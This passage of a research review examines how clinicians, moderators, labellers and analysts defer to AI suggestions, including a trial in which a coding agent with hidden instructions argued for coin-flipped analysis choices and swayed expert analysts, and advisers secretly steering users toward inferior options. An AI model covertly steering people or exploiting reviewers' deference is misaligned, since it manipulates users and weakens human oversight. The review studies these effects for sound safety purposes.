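In these experiments the clinicians decided without finding out whether the advice had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback would correct clinicians' trust in the advice over time. Its two experiments involved 223 people who said they were practising doctors, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific.

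The doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it.

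| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors kept treating the two kinds of patient differently, and at the end they rated the drug as more effective for patients labeled "high sensitivity". In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. In the first, how reliable each doctor rated the AI had no measurable relationship to how closely that doctor's treatment decisions followed the labels. Asking reviewers how much they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on it.

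Following the labels also changed the evidence the doctors saw. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, because more of the "high sensitivity" patients received the drug. A doctor who compared only the number of recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she would have to compare the treated patients in each group, and the more closely she followed the labels, the fewer treated "low sensitivity" patients she would have. This explanation doesn't apply to the second experiment, where patients recovered equally often with or without the drug, so the two groups had about the same number of recoveries.

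Vinas and colleagues consider a more charitable reading, that doctors learn to work within established classification systems and not to challenge them without strong reason. The doctors in the study knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether anyone had validated the AI. Deferring to it may have been sensible, at least for the first few patients. But the researchers also asked how well the drug had worked, and the doctors had just seen the results themselves. It is harder to see why a label should still influence their answer after 60 patients.

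The task was much simpler than medical practice, with no patient histories and only two possible actions. Prolific also relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors. So the experiments don't measure how quickly a hospital would notice a faulty classifier. But they suggest that outcome feedback alone won't correct misplaced trust, particularly when the AI's advice determines which outcomes a doctor sees.

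### Why do clinicians ignore most drug alerts?

Clinicians on real wards seem to have the opposite problem from Lyell's students, who followed most alerts, right or wrong. Clinicians override most warnings about drug interactions, according to *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a systematic review and meta-analysis. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts generally.

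Clinicians can be right to override most alerts. An article from Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90% of the alerts, and the researchers judged their response appropriate in most cases. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have missed all 28 appropriate ones, but her override rate of 100% would have been close to the 93% of a doctor who read every alert and heeded only those 28. The override rate, like the approval rate, is therefore a poor measure of how carefully people review.

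Ignoring alerts and following wrong advice can come from the same habit. People learn how often a certain kind of message is right, then respond to the kind of message instead of the particular case. If most drug alerts are irrelevant, people learn to dismiss them. Dratsch's radiologists learned to accept suggestions because the first ten were correct, and Lyell's students did so because their instructions called the alerts highly accurate. Doctors on real wards responded differently from Lyell's students to the same type of message, and only their experience differed.

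Effort and timing probably both help explain why clinicians commonly dismiss drug alerts but accept suggested diagnoses. An alert interrupts a doctor who has already made a decision, and heeding it means more work, whereas a suggested diagnosis reaches her while she is still deciding, and accepting it saves work. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes alert fatigue as a gradual change from deliberate thinking to quick rules of thumb. A clinician in that state could dismiss a familiar warning and accept a plausible diagnosis during the same shift.

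Prescribers in one hospital showed both patterns within a single alert system. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped just under 1%. The alert levels also reflected how serious the problem was, so good judgement may explain some of the difference. But reminders made up 52,146 of the roughly 124,000 alerts, and a reminder that is so rarely heeded offers almost no protection when the problem matters.

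If designers add warnings to an approval gate to make reviewers more sceptical, reviewers could learn to dismiss the warnings and still respond to the proposals as they did before.

### What experience and training change

In both imaging studies, wrong suggestions did the least harm to the most experienced readers, although neither study had more than a handful of them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar result from a Columbia University study of text-based diagnosis. Physicians remained as accurate as before when an AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale, but medical students, who had much less clinical experience, deferred to it more often.

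Experience did not protect the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. They had more than ten years of professional experience on average, but behaved much like the anonymous internet users in an earlier version of the study. The results are compatible if experience helps by giving reviewers their own answer to compare with the AI's. A radiologist who has read mammograms for 15 years has a good idea of what each category looks like, but nobody has any experience of Lyndsay syndrome. If so, experience will protect doctors least with rare diseases and new treatments, when they have most reason to want advice.

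The effect of training is less clear. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, 20 hours of training did not stop wrong recommendations from lowering physicians' scores. But as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Skitka's aviation experiments suggest they might have, since explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors, though not their omission errors.

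Information about the particular case may help more than a general course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a second trial, with 72 physicians who had AI training. Those who saw a reliability rating for each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

### Artificial cases and frequent errors

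The clinicians in these experiments worked on invented patients or old images, so their mistakes could not harm anyone. If patients could be harmed, clinicians might check the advice more carefully, but they might also agree with it more readily to protect themselves legally. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

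The advice was also wrong unusually often. After the first ten images, 30% of the suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists were wrong, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the recommendations that one group could see. Frequent errors give reviewers more chances to become suspicious, so they might catch an even smaller share of errors from a system that errs once in 200 cases. But that system would do far less harm overall, because there would be so few errors to miss.

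In Lyell and colleagues' study, correct alerts prevented about 43 omission and commission errors per 100 scenarios compared with no alerts, and wrong alerts added about 86. If both kinds of error count equally and students keep responding to alerts in the same way, alerts reduce total errors as long as they are wrong in fewer than roughly a third of scenarios. In practice, people would probably start to ignore a system long before it was wrong that often.

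A large trial of real screening supports the idea that an AI can mislead radiologists and still help them overall. The MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readings. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with the standard method. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, so the radiologists don't appear to have missed more cancers because the AI left them unmarked.

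Hospitals can't assume that every system they buy is as good as that one. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance to notice how often the model was wrong.

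## What do content moderators and data labellers do with AI suggestions?

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Data labellers assign categories or values to text and images, often so that companies can train and test AI systems on them. In both jobs, software now often suggests an answer first. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement on social media. Software automatically removes the posts it flags with the most confidence and sends less certain cases to human moderators, who also review posts that users have reported. The moderator confirms or overturns each flag, which is in effect a proposal to remove the post.

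Moderators work much faster than physicians. According to the University of Queensland (2025), moderators in India review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 15 to 20 seconds. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had more than 12 minutes per case. Moderators also have little context. Those in India were judging posts from the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, and the moderators in Calabrese and colleagues' study said they were most often unsure because of slang, unknown symbols and missing cultural background.

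Moderators can interpret the same rule differently. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of volunteer Reddit moderators, in which two moderators reviewing the same comment disagreed 13% of the time in one audit and 23% in the other. A catch rate therefore depends on whose reading of the rule counts as correct. Moderators also rarely find out whether they were right. A doctor can see whether a patient recovers, but a moderator who removes a post may hear nothing more unless its author appeals.

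Flags can also be wrong most of the time. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had people label 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022 and found that about 0.29% were hateful. The best classifier for each language put about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of its scores. A moderator reviewing those top-scoring tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, so she could dismiss every flag unread and be right about 95% of the time.

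### Professional moderators at Snapchat

Experiments on professional moderators are scarce. In one, Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat to each judge 2,400 text posts, which were described to them as reported for possible harm. The moderators saw a third of the posts on their own, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with coloured tags on the words that named a target group and the words that attacked it.

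The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average, while the general policy rule saved no time. The researchers deliberately gave wrong explanations for a fifth of the posts, but moderators were not measurably less accurate on these than when they saw no explanation. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests professionals can use an AI's explanation to work faster without being misled when it is wrong.

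The experiment provides less evidence about rubber-stamping than it might seem. Half of the wrong explanations accompanied posts that did break the rules, so confirming the flag on those posts was still correct. Only 80 of the 800 posts in each condition were innocent, so a moderator who confirmed every flag would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators' individual scores ranged from 73% to 92%. The lowest scorer must have cleared many posts labelled hateful in the reference data, so at least that moderator was not confirming every flag. But those labels came from crowd workers (people paid per task online), and a professional who disagreed with them may have been right. Every post was also presented as reported, so the study can't show how moderators would have judged the same posts without a flag.

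### Wikipedia's coloured flags

Wikipedia offers evidence on how AI flags affect everyday moderation, although its moderators are volunteers. Any editor can undo, or "revert", someone else's edit. Editors can switch on the RCFilters tool, which uses a machine-learning score of how likely each recent edit is to be damaging to mark edits with coloured flags. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied how the flags changed reverts on 23 language editions.

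Flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones, so editors would revert more of them even if nobody could see the flags. To isolate the effect of the flag, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares edits just above and just below a cut-off. Suppose every edit scoring above 0.60 gets a flag. An edit at 0.61 is hardly any worse than one at 0.59, but only the first is flagged. If damage rises smoothly with the score, a sudden jump in reverts at 0.60 must come from the flag. The researchers took edits within 0.03 of each real cut-off, fitted a trend on either side, and measured the gap between the trends at the cut-off.

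The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often editors reverted an edit. A user page is a profile page, and the absence of one suggests a newcomer.

| Flag | Who made the edit | Reverted just below the cut-off | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | All editors | about 6% | about 17% |
| | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
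| | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| "Likely damaging" | All editors | about 25% | about 47% |
| | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Very likely damaging" | All editors | about 73% | about 80% |

A "likely damaging" flag nearly doubled the chance of a revert for edits of almost the same quality. It also narrowed the gap in revert rates between registered and unregistered editors from 18 percentage points to about 6. Without a flag, moderators seem to have treated registration as a sign of good faith and let more edits by registered users through. But at the "maybe damaging" cut-off, the flag widened the gap between editors with and without a user page from under 2 points to more than 10. A flag can therefore replace a cue moderators already use or reinforce it, and it is hard to predict which will happen.

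These jumps don't necessarily show automation bias. Some moderators may have reverted an edit because they believed the flag. Others may have opened an edit they would otherwise have skipped and found real damage. TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked for bad reverts by counting how often a third editor restored the reverted edit. For unregistered editors, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" cut-off, from 3.08% of reverts to 2.81%. If flags had caused many unjustified reverts, the share should have risen, though this measure misses bad reverts that nobody noticed. The "very likely damaging" result is less reliable because bots revert edits at that level on some editions.

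### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave the same kind of job to a much larger group in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). In their study, 2,784 crowd workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, which let them control where the errors appeared.

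Everyone saw ten tables. The first three set up the experiment, and the other seven, of which four had wrong values, measured performance. The researchers varied three things independently, which produced eight groups:

- The first three values were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who marked a value as wrong either had to type in the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

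The early values made no measurable difference to how people judged the later ones. This is some evidence against the idea that reviewers quickly learn how far to trust a system, although three examples may be too few to learn from. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because it was small and most people couldn't win it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best at a hard task.

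Participants who had to type the correct value rejected fewer values overall, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who could simply move on, but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a value without making them better at telling correct values from incorrect ones. An approval gate that requires a correction or an explanation only for rejections may therefore make reviewers more willing to approve. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects.

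The kind of error mattered far more than any of these changes. Participants caught 82% of the values with a typing error, such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. They spent no more time on wrong values than on correct ones.

Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance best, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of them completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. Vinas and colleagues found that doctors' ratings of a particular AI's reliability did not predict how closely they followed it, so general attitudes to AI may be more informative than opinions of one system.

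However, hiring sceptics would not improve every gate. Four of the seven values were wrong, so a participant would have scored 57% by rejecting everything and 43% by accepting everything. A sceptic who rejected 10 percentage points more of both good and bad suggestions would gain slightly in accuracy on this task, but would lose more than 9 points in a queue where 3% of suggestions are bad. Part of the sceptics' advantage may therefore come from the task's unusually high error rate.

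### Labels with no single right answer

Many labelling tasks depend on interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. When groups of five labelled each quote without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose only 40% of the labels it had suggested. When other groups of five saw the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The suggestions didn't make labelling faster, although the groups that saw them also had to answer an extra question about each one.

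People accepted the suggestions about as often whether or not they were told that these came from an AI. This points to anchoring more than automation bias, although people who saw only "suggested tags" may have guessed that a machine had written them.

Not all of this is rubber-stamping, because several labels may fit the same quote and a suggestion can remind a labeller of a theme she overlooked. But the suggestions changed what a researcher would learn from the labels. A majority of labellers marked 4 quotes as citing data as a reason for a vaccine decision when they worked without help, and 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

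The effect also makes the AI look better than it is, because researchers often treat human labels as the correct answers when they test a model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels people made alone and 0.79 against labels people made after seeing its suggestions. Measuring how many of an AI's proposals are bad therefore requires labels from people who haven't seen the proposals. Basic comprehension checks would not have revealed the problem, since people failed them about equally often with and without suggestions.

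### Showing the evidence without the verdict

If a suggested answer pulls people towards it, a designer could show them the AI's research without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowd workers judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. A separate AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers without help.

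The researchers then focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so people had a better chance of improving on its answers. Different groups of workers saw different parts of its output.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
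| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

The full output helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, so it brought no significant gain overall. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The quotations may have remained useful because the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good ones. Search results alone made no difference, and neither did two opposing arguments from the AI.

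Accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of workers with search results and quotations decided the rest. But these workers were no longer at an approval gate, because they reached their own verdicts and had no AI proposal to accept.

In a later round, search results and quotations no longer helped the same pool of workers on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made them significantly worse. By then the workers were more practised, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need to change as they improve.

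*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem across 3,957 questions, including whether an AI had lied and whether an agent's plan was safe. Where Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong, a majority vote of three people working alone gave the right answer 36.7% of the time. When the people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, this fell to 20.6%, a loss of nearly half of the useful corrections. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed this loss, because people did better where Sonnet was right and their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

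The researchers offered people several answers to help them spot a wrong one, and hid which answer Sonnet preferred. In one set of questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. However, the comparison between people with and without assistance was observational, so it did not establish that the assistance caused the differences between them.

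### Checking an AI's findings in video adverts

Anoki, a company that makes adverts with AI, published data from its own review process in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026). AI "judges" checked each scene of 120 short product adverts for problems, such as a product with the wrong shape or garbled text on its label. Five staff reviewers had to accept or reject every finding with a click, and could add problems the judges had missed.

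The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of the scenes it flagged were defective. Agarwaal and colleagues warn that the two samples differ, so this gap may not mean that reviewers accepted many false findings. The judge flagged 70% of the scenes in the review and 47% in the separate set, so the reviewed adverts probably had more defects, which would make a larger share of the judge's flags correct.

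In the separate set, the judge flagged about 90% of the defective scenes and a third of the good ones. If it behaved the same way in the review, a rough calculation suggests that it would flag 70% of scenes only if about 65% were defective. Around 84% of its flags would then be right, so accepting 75% of its findings would not look excessive. But the judge may have raised more false alarms on these adverts, and we can't check this without independent labels for them.

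Seeing the findings led reviewers to mark many more scenes as wrong. On 60 of the adverts, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were on screen. Two reviewers who later checked the same adverts with the findings hidden marked 26% on average. One of these two had also reviewed the adverts with the findings shown, and marked 57% of scenes with them and 19% without. The data fit either of two explanations: the findings may have helped reviewers see defects that people overlook, or led them to mark good scenes as wrong.

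This reviewer also marked fewer scenes over time when the findings were hidden, dropping from 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts to 12% in the last 20. With the findings on screen, the rate was 61% at the start and 59% at the end. AI suggestions may help a tired reviewer keep noticing problems, but a reviewer who had got used to accepting them would also mark scenes at a steady rate. The reviewers didn't accept every suggestion, and rejected 153 of the 187 flags from the judge that checked pronunciation.

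### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

All of these systems ask a person about one item at a time, which is hard to sustain when a platform receives millions of posts. In 2022, Lai, Carton and colleagues proposed in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that moderators decide beforehand where to trust a model. A moderator searches past comments for a word, such as an insult, and checks how the model classified the comments containing it. If its decisions look reliable, she adds the word to a list. The system then acts on a comment only if it contains a listed word and the model predicts that it is toxic. The platform can send other comments to manual review or leave them alone.

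Reddit moderators already wrote keyword rules, but keywords alone can't distinguish insults from friendly uses of the same words. A model alone can also flag too many harmless comments. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of theirs on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down for this reason.

In an experiment with 240 crowd workers, combining the workers' rules with a model gave higher precision than the model alone, meaning that a larger share of the flagged comments were toxic. When the model was trained on comments like those it was moderating, the combination also beat keyword rules alone. When the model was trained on comments from a different source, the combination still beat the model alone, but not keyword rules alone.

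Under conditional delegation, a moderator decides on rules instead of individual comments. She makes fewer decisions and can spend longer on each, looking at many examples, but each mistake affects many more comments. Claude Code users who approve every Python script in advance face the same risk. A rule that was sound when she wrote it can also fail later as slang changes or new kinds of post appear, so someone has to keep checking how the model applies it.

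## How do an AI's arguments and framing change what reviewers decide?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave people wrong proposals and counted how many they accepted. This method works only when there is a right answer, and much expert work has none. Two competent analysts can measure the same thing in different ways, and a reviewer looking for mistakes will find none in either version. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Three researchers tested this assumption by having an agent argue for options chosen by coin flip.

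### Fifty analysts and an agent with an assigned side

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professionals who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. They used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative, where about 40% of members had signed up for it. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity.

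Each analyst had to make four decisions to reach an estimate. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) sets out the options, and 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial, gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured.

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
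| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the other farms changed over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and statistically corrects for differences between them. Analysts use both, and the two methods can give different answers from the same data.

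For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise that option when the work reached the decision and to make the strongest case for it that the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted that position. The analysts didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

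The coin flip makes it possible to measure the agent's influence without knowing which option is better. Suppose the agent has no influence and 70% of analysts choose yield per hectare. The agent argues for that option with half of all the analysts and against it with the other half. Then 70% of the first half and 30% of the second half will agree with the agent, which averages to 50%. This average stays at 50% however popular the option is, so agreement above that level must come from the agent's influence.

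Across the four decisions, the analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time. The researchers expressed the effect as a difference between two shares:

effect = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

When the two leanings are equally common, this equals twice the agreement rate minus one, or 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If no analyst opposed the agent just to be contrary, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. The other 28% would have been the same whichever side the agent took, and half of those matched the agent's side by chance.

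The figure shows how often the agent in effect made the decision, which matters only if the decision changed the outcome. It isn't a catch rate, because neither option was bad. An analyst with no strong view could reasonably accept a well-argued suggestion and save time.

### Where the influence reached the recommendation

A fifth coin flip set which final recommendation the agent would favour. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's leaning had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so the trial can't rule out zero effect. The agent's leaning also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate, but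 this result was even less certain (p = 0.110).

The researchers attribute this to how little was left to argue about by then. The analyst had an estimate, the board had a threshold, and the recommendation mostly followed from comparing the two.

But the agent had already influenced the estimate. Each of the four earlier decisions could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross a threshold of 3% to 4%. The sides the agent took on those four decisions were alone enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was not planned in advance, and a prediction from four inputs can partly fit noise when there are so few recommendations, so the 82% is weaker evidence than the 86%.

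If the result holds, checking the final recommendation is a poor safeguard. A manager could confirm that the code runs and that the recommendation follows from the estimate, and still not notice that an equally sound analysis would have led to the opposite advice. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade article, makes the same point about software design, where there is often no single right choice of library or database structure. A review that looks only for errors will miss the agent's influence on a choice between sound options.

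### People who had already taken a side

KIberblick found that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some of their agreement with the agent may therefore be due to anchoring.

In 38 cases, the analyst had expressed a preference first. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference that anchoring can't explain. The coin flip still decided whether the agent agreed, so the comparison is fair, but the numbers are small. If the cases divided about evenly, the 60% represents roughly a dozen decisions.

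One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued for different choices on two decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

These analysts would have heard an equally earnest argument for the other option if the coin had landed differently. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it, and the analysts often didn't ask. Careful people should change their minds after hearing a good argument, but if they hear only the best case for one side, they learn little about which side is stronger, even if every statement in it is true. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could argue for each option or ask for the user's view first, but these remedies need their own tests.

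### Whose reasons were they?

After the task, the analysts explained each decision without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their choices accurately. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

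The analysts could have answered this way without mistaking the agent's ideas for their own, although several press reports presented the answers as evidence that they had. The survey asked why they chose one option over another, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give that argument without mentioning where it came from. There are also a limited number of standard reasons for choosing difference-in-differences, so an analyst who repeated one of the agent's points may have known it for years. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

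Either way, a manager could not have told from the explanations how much the agent had influenced the work. They contained relevant technical reasons and, in most cases, no sign that an AI had supplied the preference. The analysts' confidence ratings would not have helped much either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation on it), those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who went against it at least once averaged 73.

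Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI were among the characteristics that did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, such as one between newer and more experienced analysts.

### Fewer serious flaws

The analysts who worked with the agent also seem to have done better work. The researchers recruited 61 people, and 11 of them chose not to use the agent. Graders who did not know which analyses used the agent found serious flaws in method or code in 3 of the 50 done with it (6%) and 6 of the 11 done without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

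The gap in flaws is unlikely to be due to luck. If both groups were equally prone to serious flaws, the smaller group would have six or more of the nine by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. But the 11 chose to work alone, and people who turn down a coding agent may differ in skill, in how seriously they take a paid exercise, or in how well they know the software. Any of these could affect the quality of their work, so the comparison is a reason to take the benefit seriously but can't establish its size.

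In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science took the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who handed more of the work to the agent got further through the assessment, but their solutions were invalid more often. Those with more expertise tended to break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output, and got less done as a result.

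The two studies are compatible because one compares using an agent with not using one, while the other compares people who rely on it heavily with people who rely on it less. The cooperative's analysts had also passed a test of causal inference before they started, whereas Iqbal's participants included people who knew less about the subject. An agent may help a qualified person avoid coding errors and still lead an unqualified person into work whose validity she can't judge.

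So removing the agent would be a crude response to the 86%. By using it, the analysts may have avoided a high risk of serious flaws but lost control over decisions that had several good options. That could be a fair trade for the cooperative's board, provided it knew that the answer depended on those decisions.

### Would an ordinary agent have the same influence?

Unlike most agents, the one in the trial was instructed to pick a side and defend it. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience, according to KIberblick. People working in their own field, on a question they care about, might hold on to their views more firmly. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This weakens the protection against choosing an analysis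 to suit the data, but it could hardly account for an effect of 72 points.

Even when the researchers ran an agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Such default choices are in one respect worse than the assigned sides, because they would push nearly all analysts in the same direction. In the experiment, coin flips pushed some of the 50 analysts one way and some the other, so the influence roughly cancelled out. If ten teams used the same agent to study the same question and agreed, a reader might mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations. Herdagdelen and colleagues also warn about this kind of false consensus.

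In hiring, individually defensible choices can add up to something plainly wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants of different races, whose CVs the researchers had matched for quality. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people selected candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

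In each of these decisions, the reviewer picked a qualified person, so an auditor examining one decision alone would have no reason to object. The harm appears only across many decisions, where an employer could find it by comparing selection rates between groups. Even participants who thought poorly of the AI's recommendations were sometimes affected by the bias, so a low opinion of an AI isn't enough to keep its bias out of a decision.

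People also follow an AI towards worse options. Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of steering users towards an inferior option. Their 233 participants rated four options for everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, before and after talking to an adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior options by as much as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called one of the two kinds of steering adviser helpful, and 78.9% called the other helpful.

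Some of the inferior options were products that did not exist, so these users could have been misled about facts, whereas the cooperative's analysts were not. The participants also weren't experts checking someone else's work. Still, the experiment rules out a reassuring interpretation of the coin-flip trial, that people follow an AI only when the choice makes no difference.

### Does a rationale make people accept bad advice?

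An agent that argues for an option both states a preference and gives reasons for it. The coin-flip trial can't show which influenced the analysts, because the agent always did both. Other researchers have separated the two by giving some people only a recommendation and others the same kind of recommendation with an explanation.

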